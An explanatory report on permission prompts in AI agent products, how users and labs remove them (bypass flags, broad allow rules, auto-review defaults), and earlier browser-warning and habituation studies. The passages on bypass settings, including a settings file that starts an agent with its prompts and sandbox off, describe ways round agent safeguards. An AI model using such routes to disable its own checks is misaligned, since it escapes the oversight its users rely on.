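# Usability pressure and safety prompts in AI agent products

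## Permission prompts in AI agents and the ways users switch them off

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account, that works through a task in many steps, choosing each one based on the last. An agent's mistakes can delete files, send messages or spend money, whereas a chatbot's usually affect only the text it displays. Most agent products therefore include some safety friction, meaning any step that makes a harmful action less likely but takes extra time or effort. A common form is the permission prompt, or confirmation, which asks the user to allow or deny an action before the agent takes it. Users often find these prompts tiresome and look for ways to turn them off. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic stopped showing most of them by default in its coding agent.

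The prompts exist because agents make mistakes. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a test in which the model behind an early browser agent handled 100 everyday requests, such as purchases and email management, without safeguards. OpenAI counted 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight took only minutes to reverse, but the other five included an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. Prompts also guard against prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions that an attacker planted in a web page or file, and overreach, in which the agent goes beyond what the user's task authorized.

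### A coding task from request to finish

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a failing test. The session is in Manual mode, where the user reviews most actions. The model first reads the relevant files and searches the project without needing approval, because Claude Code recognizes a fixed set of read-only commands, which Anthropic's documentation lists. The first permission prompt appears when the model tries to change a source file. The user can approve that one edit or all edits for the rest of the session.

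Next the model tries to run the project's tests. The prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command (`npm test`) and the line "This command requires approval". It offers up to four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for this command; yes, and switch to auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place; and no. Answering no stops the work unless the user adds a reason, which the model then takes into account as it continues.

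If the tests still fail, the model edits the code and runs them again. Saving the finished change to the project's history triggers another prompt, as does uploading it to the team's shared copy. A user who approves each action individually has by then answered six prompts for one small repair, probably all for things they wanted done.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the company's coding agent, Codex, normally works inside a sandbox, an enforced boundary on the files, network and commands an agent can reach. Codex edits files and runs commands within the project folder without asking, but stops to ask permission when a step needs the network or a file outside the folder. When fixing a bug, for example, it could make its edits and run tests without a prompt, then stop because the fix needed a new package from the internet.

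### A purchase in ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent operates a web browser for people who may never have used a command line. OpenAI worked out its confirmation policy for the agent's predecessor, Operator, using the example of buying shoes. The agent searches for shoes, goes to the retailer's checkout page and places the order. Searching is harmless, but a wrong order costs the user money or causes them trouble, so the policy requires a safeguard at the purchase. OpenAI ranked actions by how much harm they could do and how easily they could be reversed. It ruled out some tasks altogether, such as buying or selling stocks.

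According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the agent asks for confirmation before it finalizes an action that affects the outside world, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. When a site needs a login, the agent pauses and hands the browser to the user, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*. On sensitive sites such as email and banking, "watch mode" pauses the work whenever the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation.

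In Claude Code, the program surrounding the model enforces the permission rules, and nothing the model decides can change them. In ChatGPT agent, the model learned during training when to ask for confirmation, so it can fail to ask. In OpenAI's tests, the agent asked in 91% of the cases where it should have, which OpenAI considers an underestimate, and in all cases that involved financial transactions.

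### Warnings, permission prompts and tired reviewers

Designers use warnings to tell users that something is probably dangerous and to recommend the safer choice. For example, browsers show a full-page warning before opening a suspected scam site. The safer choice there is to turn back, so researchers can treat the click-through rate, the share of warnings that users override, as a rough measure of failure.

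A permission prompt usually doesn't recommend an answer. The prompt for `npm test`, for example, appears because of the kind of action involved, whether or not that particular command is risky. Most requests are harmless, so approving them is usually right. A high approval rate (97% in Claude Code, by Anthropic's count) is therefore weaker evidence of carelessness than an equally high click-through rate on warnings would be. The distinction between permission prompts and warnings is not always sharp. Operator's watch-mode message came close to a warning because it stated that the site handled sensitive data and suggested enlarging the browser view.

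Repeated permission prompts can lead to habituation and approval fatigue. Habituation is the weakening of attention to a stimulus that is repeated without consequence. Approval fatigue is approving requests without examining them, after many requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) uses the term for users who stop closely checking what they approve. Habituation is one possible cause of approval fatigue, but a user may also deliberately decide, after forty harmless requests, that checking the next one is not worth the time. Other users cannot judge the requests because, for example, they cannot read shell commands. A new prompt design might regain users' attention, but it will not give them the knowledge they need to judge a request.

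### How a prompt disappears

The narrowest way for users to switch off permission prompts is to answer one with "always allow" or "don't ask again". In Claude Code, this answer lasts until the end of the session for file edits and permanently within the project for commands. Claude Code offers the option only when the prompt can show everything the answer would permit.

For commands, that answer creates an allow rule, a standing setting that lets a class of actions run without a prompt. Users can also write allow rules by hand, which can be far broader. A rule for `git log` covers one harmless way of viewing a project's history, while a rule for `git` covers every command of that program. A rule for `python` permits almost anything, since a Python script can do almost anything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found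 that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with `python`. One settings file always allowed the command that starts another copy of Codex with its prompts and sandbox off. In Claude Code, users can also write "ask" rules, which force a prompt, and "deny" rules, which block an action. Both override any allow rule.

Bypass mode turns off permission prompts. Both companies gave the setting a name meant to discourage its use: `--dangerously-skip-permissions` in Claude Code and `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox` (alias `--yolo`) in Codex. The Codex version also removes the sandbox. Claude Code still stops in a few cases, including to ask before certain dangerous deletions. According to Anthropic's changelog, since September 23, 2026, Claude Code denies the command if no one answers that prompt within two minutes, so that unattended sessions can continue.

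Some settings turn off prompts but still restrict the agent much more than bypass mode does. Codex's "never ask" setting leaves the sandbox in place, and the agent does what it can within it. Claude Code's "don't ask" mode refuses nearly every action that would otherwise have caused a prompt.

Automated review and sandboxes replace the permission prompt with another safeguard. In automated review, a model approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the manual page for the Codex version, calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant." A sandbox makes many prompts unnecessary because the agent's actions cannot reach anything outside its boundary, but someone has to configure each new capability the agent needs.

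Users can make all of these choices themselves, but a lab can also change the default, which affects people who never opened the settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a change whose effect depended on users' existing settings. Anthropic moved users who had not chosen a mode to automated review and notified them. Those who had chosen another mode might see a one-time question about switching, and defaults pinned by an administrator did not change. Anyone could still return to Manual mode.

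In practice, the two kinds of removal, by labs and by users, overlap. The lab decides which options for turning off prompts appear in the prompt itself, such as "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which the user only has to select. Developers can share permission settings through a project's files, so one person's allow rule can stop prompts from appearing for colleagues. A lab can also undo a user's removal. For example, auto mode suspends allow rules broad enough to run arbitrary code and restores them when the user leaves the mode.

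### Where the pressure comes from

Interrupted work is the most obvious source of usability pressure. Anthropic's launch post *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes the old default as asking before every file write and shell command. Anthropic conceded that users could not start a large task and walk away. The company later said users faced dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of a project. A sandbox reduces the number of prompts but does not eliminate them. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, 720 fell outside the sandbox, and each would have interrupted someone in manual mode.

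Permission prompts cause more delay when one person runs several agents at once, because every agent that stops waits for the same person. As Trębacz and colleagues put it, "A personal team of expert agents cannot halt production every few minutes". Prompts are even more disruptive during long unattended tasks. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a collection of customer stories, one user recalls starting an agent at 10 p.m. and finding three finished code changes in the morning, after it had worked until 5 a.m. With manual prompts, a question at 10:05 would have stopped the work until the user woke up. Such stories are marketing, but any agent that needs approval while its user sleeps would face the same delay.

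Competition probably adds to the pressure, although neither company's launch post gives it as a reason. A developer tired of approving every edit in Claude Code can try Codex, which edits files inside the project folder without asking for approval. The labs can also use higher productivity as a selling point. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its business plans submit about 25% more code changes, though early adopters may already have been more productive.

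Both companies argue that interruptions are a safety problem as well as an annoyance. Trębacz and colleagues contend that frustrated users switch to full access, write overly broad rules or approve commands they do not understand, so the prompt weakens the protection it was meant to provide. The argument is strongest for people who would otherwise choose bypass mode, where a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start. It is weaker for users who read the prompts, because they give up a working check, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how well the replacement performs.

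### Defaults from 2025 to late 2026

| Date | Product | Change |
|---|---|---|
| January 23, 2025 | Operator | OpenAI previews a browser agent that asks before purchases and emails |
| July 17, 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI keeps confirmations and watch mode in the successor |
| March 24, 2026 | Claude Code | Anthropic previews auto mode on its Team plan, as an option |
| Late April 2026 | Codex | Trębacz and colleagues announce Auto-review, also as an option |
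| July 10, 2026 | Claude Code | Anthropic makes auto mode generally available |
| August 14, 2026 | Claude Code | Anthropic makes auto mode the default for new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans |
| September 28, 2026 | Claude Code | Anthropic extends the default to interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider |
| Late October 2026 | Most Claude apps | Anthropic begins to make auto mode the default on Pro, Max and Team plans |

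The August change took effect on the announced day, as Hall reported in *PSA* (2026) for the news site 9to5Mac. OpenAI had not made a similar change by mid-2026. Codex still sent approval requests to the user unless someone chose Auto-review, and ChatGPT agent still asked for confirmation before high-impact actions.

Some later changes tightened approval requirements. In the first week of June, Anthropic (2026) added a prompt before Claude Code writes files that can run code, even for users who had chosen to accept edits automatically. On September 29, the company extended auto mode to some runs with no user present, then reversed the change. According to Anthropic's current documentation, such runs start in Manual mode unless someone has set another mode, and Claude Code denies any action that needs approval unless the operator has arranged for it in advance.

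New prompts can also be short-lived. On November 3, Anthropic added a check that asked the user before a web or shell action sent their account email address over the network. Six days later, it narrowed the check to one kind of shell command, which Claude Code now refuses without asking. According to the changelog, Anthropic made the change because other commands and scheduled runs had been stopping at the prompt.

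## Browser field experiments on the design and wording of warnings

Browser makers had to deal with users ignoring safety warnings long before AI labs did. In four studies published between 2013 and 2015, researchers at Google and several universities measured how people responded to these warnings during ordinary browsing. Two also tested redesigned warnings on randomly chosen users.

### Malware, phishing and certificate warnings

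Browsers show a malware warning when a site could infect the user's computer, and a phishing warning when a site tries to trick people into giving away passwords or other details. At the time of these studies, Chrome and Firefox both used Google's Safe Browsing list of dangerous sites. The list produced so few false alarms that the ideal click-through rate for both warnings was close to zero.

An SSL warning, or certificate warning, means the browser could not verify its connection to a site. SSL is the encryption that keeps others on the network from reading or altering what a user sends. Before opening an encrypted connection, the browser checks the site's certificate, a digital document used to verify the site's identity. The check fails when an attacker on the network is impersonating the site, but also when the owner has let the certificate expire or misconfigured the server. The browser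 usually cannot tell these cases apart, so a user who overrides an SSL warning may well be right to do so.

Early laboratory studies suggested that most people ignored warnings, as Akhawe and Felt recount in *Alice in Warningland* (2013). Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008) told 60 participants that they were taking part in a shopping study, then sent them fake shopping emails. The scam fooled 90% of those who saw Internet Explorer's non-interrupting warning, 45% of those who saw its interrupting one, and none of those who saw Firefox's interrupting one. Sunshine and colleagues (2009) asked 100 people to look up information online and showed them SSL warnings as they did so. On a bank's site, 90% overrode the warnings in Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7, and 55% overrode the one in Firefox 3, which took more work to override.

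The laboratory setting probably raised these numbers. When other researchers repeated the SSL study, more than 40% of their participants said it had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

Telemetry largely avoids that problem because it covers people's ordinary browsing, when their own passwords and computers are at risk. With users' consent, browsers send their makers usage statistics, which can include how often a user saw a warning, left the page or clicked through. A browser maker can also show a small random group a different version of a warning and compare the results. For privacy reasons, the statistics in these studies left out which site had triggered the warning.

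### What users did with 25 million warnings

Akhawe and Felt counted 25,405,944 individual displays of warnings in the spring and early summer of 2013. Click-through rates differed widely by browser and type of warning.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users obeyed most warnings of every type except Chrome's SSL warning. The Firefox SSL figure is the least certain because it comes from people testing a pre-release version and from only 10,976 impressions, compared with 16.7 million for Chrome's SSL figure.

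Chrome users overrode SSL warnings twice as often as Firefox users. Getting past the warning took one click in Chrome and three in Firefox, but the number of clicks doesn't seem to explain the difference. Chrome users also clicked through malware and phishing warnings more often, even though those took two clicks in Chrome and one in Firefox. About 85% of the Firefox users who reached the last SSL dialog confirmed it. Akhawe and Felt suspected that people make a single decision when they see a warning, and that another click rarely changes their minds.

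Part of the 37-percentage-point gap between the browsers' click-through rates came from what each browser counted. When the certificate check failed on certain important sites, including Google, PayPal and Twitter, Chrome gave users no way to proceed, so its click-through rate excluded those cases. Firefox usually let users decide. If people are especially careful on such sites, this difference could account for up to 15 points of the gap. Firefox also remembered exceptions by default, whereas Chrome counted a new override each time a user returned to the same faulty site.

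Chrome users did respond to the content of the warning. Its first paragraph named the problem, and the click-through rate varied accordingly:

- 81.8% when the certificate came from an issuer the computer did not trust
- 62.8% when the certificate belonged to a different site name
- 57.4% when the certificate had expired

Firefox put this information in its final dialog, where the type of error had little effect on users' decisions. Akhawe and Felt took the contrast with Chrome as a sign that details in the main text can influence people. Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of SSL warnings, and no one in the Firefox sample opened "Technical Details".

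Of the Chrome users who overrode an SSL warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, while the same share of those who left the page took 3.5 seconds. Users decided fastest about the most common error, an untrusted issuer. About half of those decisions came within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for mismatched names and 2.7 for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt saw this as evidence of warning fatigue. Some of the fast clicks may have been sensible, though, since a person who regularly uses a site with a self-signed certificate doesn't need to read the warning again.

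Technical skill did not reliably make people more cautious. Linux users clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users. Linux attracts less malware, but it offers no extra protection against giving a password to a fake site. People running the earliest test versions of the browsers also overrode some warnings much more often. However, Linux users were more careful than Windows users with Chrome's malware warning, and operating system and browser version are only rough indicators of skill.

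### Testing pictures, extra steps and style

The difference between the browsers might have come from their users as much as from their warnings. *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues, 2014) tried to separate the two by putting a copy of Firefox's warning into Chrome. For ten days in August 2013, Chrome randomly assigned some of its users to one of seven versions of the warning: the normal one, three variations with a picture added, and three based on Firefox's. The experiment collected 130,754 impressions.

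| SSL warning shown in Chrome | Click-through rate |
|---|---|
| Normal Chrome warning | 67.9% |
| With a policeman | 68.9% |
| With a criminal | 66.5% |
| With a red traffic light | 68.8% |
| Copy of Firefox's warning | 56.1% |
| Firefox copy without its human figure | 55.9% |
| Firefox copy in Google's colors and buttons | 55.8% |

Switching to a copy of Firefox's warning cut the click-through rate by 12 points. The copy lacked Firefox's final dialog, which might have removed about 8 more points. Felt and colleagues therefore estimated that design explained between a third and a half of the original gap between the browsers. The rest had to come from other factors, such as differences between the browsers' users.

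The researchers used the pictures to test a psychological theory that people behave more responsibly when they feel watched. Both the policeman and the criminal stared straight at the user. The policeman did not reduce overrides, but the criminal lowered the rate by 1.4 percentage points. This drop was statistically significant but of little practical use, and the researchers thought fear might explain it better than the feeling of being watched. Removing the human figure from the copy of the Firefox warning made no difference.

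The three Firefox versions hid the button for proceeding until the user clicked "I Understand the Risks". Of the people who clicked this, 98% also clicked the button it revealed. That figure excludes any people who would have clicked a visible button but never found the hidden one. About 15% of those who reached Firefox's final dialog, which contained more technical information, did not proceed. An extra step may therefore need to demand more than a simple click to change many decisions.

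Felt and colleagues had also expected a warning in Google's house style to be less effective because it would blend in with other Google products, but it performed the same as the plain gray version. By elimination, they thought Firefox's advantage came from its text, layout or choice of default button, though this experiment had not varied those separately.

### Rewriting the text of Chrome's SSL warning

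The team's next project, *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015), changed both the wording and the look of the warning. The team mainly wanted users to understand the danger well enough to make an informed decision. If that failed, they at least wanted users to make the safe choice.

The old warning was titled "The site's security certificate is not trusted!" and explained in a long paragraph that "the server presented a certificate issued by an entity that is not trusted" by the computer's operating system. The new warning was titled "Your connection is not private". Its text was one sentence, beginning "Attackers might be trying to steal your information", which named the site and gave passwords, messages and credit cards as examples. The redesign moved technical details behind a link marked "Advanced". A standard readability formula put the new text at about a sixth-grade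 reading level, down from eleventh grade.

Earlier research had recommended that warnings be simple, brief, nontechnical and specific. Felt and colleagues found that they could not fully follow all of this advice at once, because a short paragraph with no technical terms has little room to explain how someone can intercept a connection. They gave up some detail to keep the text short.

The researchers tested comprehension with one-question surveys that people answered to get past a website's paywall, and collected 7,537 responses. Each survey showed a plain mock-up with the text of the new warning, the old Chrome warning, or the warning from Firefox, Safari or Internet Explorer.

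One question asked whether someone who ignored the warning while checking email might get malware on their computer or have their email read by a hacker. The second answer is correct because the attacker is on the network between the user and the site. Only 37.7% chose it after reading the old Chrome text, and 49.2% after reading the new one. The new text had the highest share of correct answers of the five texts, but that share was no better than random guessing.

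Another question was what information a hacker could see if the user ignored a warning on a particular site. After reading the new text, 12% of people chose the right answer for Facebook, photos that friends had posted, and 18% chose the right answer for Bank of America, bank statements. Most people picked "All of the above", which included documents on their own computer. The old text produced nearly the same results.

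Respondents did better when asked to judge how likely an attack was. They thought an attack was more likely if the warning appeared while they were paying bills online than while they were watching movies. That fits the researchers' view that banks should cause fewer false alarms because they tend to maintain their sites well. But respondents may have answered this way without understanding false alarms, because they assumed that hackers prefer bank accounts.

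### Opinionated design and the gap between understanding and obeying

Chrome's new warning used what Felt and colleagues call opinionated design, the use of visual cues to promote the recommended choice. The old warning gave the safe and unsafe choices equal prominence. The new one made the safe choice a bright blue button and the unsafe choice a dark gray text link that appeared only after the user clicked "Advanced".

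The team tested text and design separately on pre-release versions of Chrome in the summer of 2014, with at least 4,000 impressions of each warning. Adherence was 30.9% for the old warning, 32.1% for the new text in the old design, and 58.3% for the new text in the new design. A yellow background, which the researchers had expected to help, produced lower adherence (53.3%) than a gray one.

Google then released the gray version to everyone. Among ordinary users who shared their statistics, adherence rose from 37% in the last month of the old warning to 62% after the change. Each period had more than 20 million impressions. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes could have contributed, but the increase was close to that in the controlled experiment. Adherence was still 61% around the end of 2014. Felt and colleagues concluded that novelty alone could not explain the improvement,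 especially since most users saw at most one SSL warning a month.

Comprehension and adherence improved almost independently of each other. The new text raised the share of correct answers about the source of the threat by 11.5 percentage points but raised adherence by only 1.2. The new design, with the same text, then raised adherence by another 26 points. A warning can therefore persuade many more people to turn back without teaching them what the danger is. The people surveyed were not the people who encountered the warnings, so the results do not show whether those who understood the threat were more likely to obey.

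How much this gap matters depends on how often the warning is correct. A user who understands an SSL warning can override it for a neglected hobby site but heed it on a bank's, while one who just follows the blue button will turn back from both. Turning back does little harm with malware warnings, which are nearly always correct. But some of the extra adherence to SSL warnings came from people abandoning safe sites. The researchers accepted this because caution was safer and they hoped losing visitors would push site owners to fix their certificates.

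The experiment also did not separate the effect of the button's color from the effect of hiding the link. Some people may have turned back because they saw no other option. Others may have opened the site in a different browser, which Chrome would still have counted as adherence. Felt and colleagues wanted to convince users without confusing or tricking them, so they watched Chrome's help forum for complaints. They found none from people who could not find the link, but people who did not know it existed would have had little reason to complain.

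### Familiar sites and distrust of the warning

Within a single year, the daily share of users who overrode the same Chrome malware warning ranged from 7% to 37%, a variation that the warning's wording and appearance can't explain. Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues (2014), in *Your Reputation Precedes You*, suspected that people trusted familiar sites more than they trusted the browser. Chrome already kept a browsing history on each computer, so the team had it report whether a blocked site was in that history, without identifying the site.

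Across 3,875,758 malware warnings in early 2014, users clicked through 25.4% of those for sites they had visited before and 13.1% of those for new sites. The daily rate stayed between about 9% and 17% for new sites but ranged from 16% to 54% for familiar ones. The daily share of warnings for familiar sites did not explain this variation, so something else must have affected how people judged sites they knew.

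News coverage may affect whether people heed warnings. Twice in February 2013, trouble at an advertising network caused malware warnings on well-known sites. The first time, news outlets repeated the advertising company's claim that the warning was a false alarm, and users overrode 15% of the warnings. Five days later, press reports and social media posts urged people to heed the warnings, and the rate fell to 8%. Almuhimedi and colleagues treat the comparison as anecdotal, but it suggests that people look beyond the browser for advice.

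The team also surveyed about 1,400 people recruited online, most of them comfortable with technology. Each person saw screenshots of two malware warnings, either one for YouTube and one for an unknown blog, or two for YouTube reached from different places. In the basic version of the first comparison, 37% said they would continue to YouTube and 3% to the blog. Survey answers are a poor guide to how often people would really click, but the difference matches the browsing data. It mattered much less whether the link to YouTube came from a friend's Facebook post or a disreputable lyrics site.

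Their explanations were often reasonable but incomplete. Many thought the warning must be a mistake because YouTube was a reputable site they used all the time. They did not realize that attackers can temporarily take over a legitimate site or put malicious code in its advertisements. Chrome's warning already included a sentence saying that a site could be dangerous even if earlier visits had been safe, but people had either missed it or not believed it. Almuhimedi and colleagues recommended a separate warning for well-known sites, with text explaining that the site is normally safe but someone has compromised it.

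Some participants also confused malware warnings with SSL warnings, which they remembered as false alarms. Both were mostly red at the time, so the unreliable SSL warnings may have made people trust the reliable malware warnings less. Google later reserved the red background for malware and phishing warnings.

Almuhimedi and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the option to override Google's malware warning, even though the warning was rarely wrong. Without it, a determined user might turn off Safe Browsing and lose its protection on every other site. Or the user might open the page in another browser that did not block it, and face the same danger without a warning.

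### What click-through rates leave out

Telemetry shows whether users overrode a warning, but not whether doing so was a mistake. Akhawe and Felt point out that a user may click through without reading the warning, or may have good reason to think it is wrong. Telemetry records both cases the same way. This matters little for malware and phishing warnings, because nearly every override is dangerous. For SSL warnings, however, the researchers did not know which ones came from real attacks. A redesign could therefore raise adherence mainly by turning people away from harmless sites, and the statistics would not distinguish this from protecting them from attacks.

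Reeder, Felt and colleagues (2018), in *An experience sampling study of user reactions to browser warnings*, asked more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users, as they browsed, why they had just obeyed or overridden a real warning. The reasons varied and depended on the situation. Reeder and colleagues found no single dominant failure, such as habituation, and concluded that further progress would require clearing up many smaller misunderstandings. Their method relies on people to report their own motives accurately, which is hard after a decision that may have taken two seconds. In later Google research on website permission prompts, Harbach's *Websites Need Your Permission Too* paired telemetry from over 100 million Chrome installations with 25,706 survey responses.

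The click-through rates from 2013 to 2015 are historical, because browsers have since changed their warnings and most websites now use encrypted connections. In October 2026, Chrome began asking all users for permission before opening a site without encryption. Before that, it only labeled such pages "Not Secure". DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, explain that users can overlook the label, which appears only after the insecure connection has exposed their data.

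Before making the new message the default, Google tested how often it would interrupt people. Google's *Chrome Security* describes a trial in which the median user saw less than one message a week. Users who find the messages too cumbersome can turn them off in Chrome's settings, according to Chromium's *Adapting your website for Chrome’s “Ask-before-HTTP” warning*.

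## Studies of what repetition does to attention

How often people see a warning depends partly on how long the browser remembers their last answer. Someone who overrides an SSL warning on a badly maintained site will probably go back there, and the browser can either repeat the warning or apply the earlier decision. Designers of coding agents face a similar choice when they offer "don't ask again". In *A Week to Remember* (2016), Weinberger and Felt tested several policies for how long to remember Chrome users' decisions.

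### How long Chrome should remember an override

Weinberger and Felt compared eight browsers and found four policies. The most common was to forget an override when the browser closed. Two browsers remembered overrides permanently, Firefox offered both options with permanent as the default, and one browser did not allow overrides. Chrome's engineers had originally chosen to forget overrides at closing largely because it was easy to program.

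If Chrome forgets an override quickly, it repeats the warning, which may teach people that warnings are false alarms. Remembering the override for longer extends the exposure of anyone who wrongly overrides a warning during a real attack. The researchers could not tell which warnings came from attacks, so they relied on two indirect measures: adherence, or how often people obeyed warnings, and the regret rate, or how often people obeyed a warning they had earlier overridden, once Chrome's memory of the override had expired.

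Chrome randomly assigned users to six policies. The experiment ran for three months so that even the longest memories could start to expire. The researchers then collected 1,614,542 warning impressions over 28 days.

| How long Chrome remembered an override | Adherence | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|
| Until the browser closed | 56.4% | 16.0% |
| One day | 63.0% | 15.7% |
| Three days | 66.8% | 17.4% |
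| One week | 69.9% | 20.6% |
| One month | 74.4% | 25.6% |
| Three months | 75.3% | 25.9% |

The 19-point range in adherence is close to the 25 points that Chrome gained from its complete redesign of the warning. Weinberger and Felt accepted a rise of up to five points in the regret rate, and a one-week policy gave the highest adherence within that limit. They acknowledged that another company might weigh the two measures differently. Google adopted the one-week policy in September 2015. Across 9.3 million later impressions, adherence was 71.8% and the regret rate was 18.2%. Chrome also discards an override early if the site later presents a valid certificate, because the original problem may have been an attacker on one network.

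The higher adherence does not show that users became more attentive, because adherence is the share of warnings obeyed, and a longer memory removes the repeat warnings that people were most likely to override. Suppose someone opens the same faulty site every day for a week, overriding the warning each time, and once turns back from a different site. If Chrome forgets each decision after a day, that person sees eight warnings and obeys one, an adherence rate of 12.5%. If Chrome remembers for a week, they see two warnings and obey one, a rate of 50%. Weinberger and Felt hoped that fewer false alarms would make people take the remaining warnings more seriously, but their data cannot separate that effect from the removal of repeat warnings. The experiment is better evidence that Chrome can leave out many repeat warnings without a large increase in reversed decisions.

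In surveys a few months after the change, few users knew how long Chrome remembered their answer. Most respondents, 58% of Australians and 51% of Americans, wanted Chrome to remember it only while they were using the site. Only 8% and 18%, respectively, wanted Chrome to remember it forever.

### Attention over days and weeks

Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues tried to observe attention more directly in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which estimates brain activity from changes in blood oxygen. Activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply by the second time people saw a warning and then kept falling, according to the abstract as quoted in Schneier on Security's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (2015). The decline was smaller for "polymorphic" warnings, which change their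 appearance, both in the scans and in a separate test that tracked mouse movements.

An earlier brain-scanning study by Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2014) found a similar decline for pictures of ordinary software, although it was steeper for security warnings. They concluded that habituation is a natural result of how the brain works and does not mean that users are lazy or careless. A weaker brain response is not necessarily a problem, because people need less effort to recognize something familiar and may still respond to it correctly.

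Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), followed the decline for longer and also measured behavior. In their first experiment, each of 15 people lay in a scanner at the same time of day on five consecutive days while a camera tracked their eyes. Each person saw 20 warnings that always looked the same and 20 that varied by adding a symbol, turning the background red, jiggling or zooming in. Each warning appeared for three seconds, four times a day, among pictures of ordinary software.

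People examined the images less closely as the week went on. The average number of fixations, the brief stops the eye makes while scanning a picture, fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. In the researchers' statistical model, each repetition within a day reduced the count by about 0.31 for unchanging warnings and 0.20 for varied ones. Attention recovered by about 0.4 fixations overnight, which was not enough to make up for the decline. Attention to varied warnings fell more slowly, but it recovered no better overnight than attention to unchanging ones.

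Hardly anyone sees 160 security warnings a day, so the second experiment used a more realistic number. For three working weeks, the researchers asked 102 students to install and rank three apps a day on their own Android phones, using an app store built for the study. Before each installation, a screen listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers prohibited four permissions, including permission to delete photos and to charge purchases to the user's credit card. Students had to pass a quiz on the prohibited permissions before they started, and the researchers told them they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many apps that requested them.

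The students saw about five of these screens each weekday. Only a little over a third listed a prohibited permission, so in this respect they resembled an agent's permission prompts more than a browser's malware warnings. Students whose screen always looked the same rejected 87% of the prohibited requests at the start and 55% at the end. For those whose screen kept changing, the rate fell from 87% to 76%. The changing version used 16 designs, half of them animated, and switched to new ones every four days. Students in both groups were more likely to reject a prohibited request after at least a day's break.

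Habituation may not explain the whole decline. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a prohibited app, and Vance and colleagues acknowledge that some may have stopped believing the warnings. Refusing also took more work, because at least one of the first three apps a student chose always requested a prohibited permission, and anyone who followed the rules had to find a replacement. Students could therefore learn that ignoring the warnings was harmless and quicker. But these factors applied equally to both groups, so they are unlikely to explain the 21-point gap between the groups at the end.

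### Dialogs that force people to look

A dialog can also require attention instead of trying to attract it with a changing design. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested dialogs that disabled the risky option until an animation had finished or the user had interacted with the most important text. Users had to run the cursor across that text in the "swipe" version and retype it in the "type" version.

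The first of their three experiments involved 2,277 people recruited online, who thought they were reviewing games. One game's website asked them to install what looked like an update to Silverlight, a Microsoft browser plugin. The dialog named the publisher as either "Microsoft" or "Miicr0s0ft". With an ordinary dialog, the suspicious name made almost no difference, and 61% of people who saw it installed the update, compared with 63% of those who saw the genuine name. When people had to retype the publisher's name, 32% installed the update with the suspicious name and 60% installed the one with the genuine name.

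The second, much smaller experiment showed a possible drawback of typing. A game requested access either to a harmless website cookie or to every file on the computer. Typing reduced approvals of the dangerous request from 51% to 7%, but also reduced approvals of the harmless one from 57% to 23%. These figures are imprecise because the typing groups had only about 30 people each, but some of the apparent gain in safety may have come from people giving up on a tedious dialog.

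The third experiment tested repetition by having people spend up to five minutes dismissing the same dialog as many times as they could. The first two had shown each person the dialog only once. One field in the dialog counted how many times they had dismissed it. Halfway through, the field changed to an instruction to press "No" to finish the study early. Only 14% of people with an ordinary dialog followed the instruction the first time it appeared, compared with 58% of those who had to swipe and about 74% of those who had to type.

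Highlighting the field in yellow and black had worked well in the first experiment, when people saw the dialog only once. Among people used to the dialog, it was almost useless, and just 15% responded immediately. A test that shows each person a new design only once can therefore make the design look more effective than it will be in regular use.

People took a median of 37 seconds to deal with their first swipe dialog because they had to work out what to do. With practice this fell to under five seconds, but swiping still added three or four seconds to every dialog. Retyping took even longer, and Bravo-Lillo and colleagues suggested reserving it for decisions where a mistake would be especially serious.

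### An attempt to repeat the results

The 2013 experiment compared designs only after heavy repetition, so it could not show how much attention people had lost. The team's follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014), varied the number of dialogs people saw before the change. With an ordinary dialog, the share of people who responded to the change fell to a third as repetition increased. The share did not fall with the swipe and type versions, which the researchers described as apparently resilient to habituation.

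In *Replication*, Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019) reran part of the study with the original software. The table shows the share of people who responded to the change the first time it appeared.

| Dialogs before the change | Ordinary, 2014 | Ordinary, 2019 | Swipe, 2014 | Swipe, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 28% | 58% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 22% | 58% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 15% | 55% | 37% |

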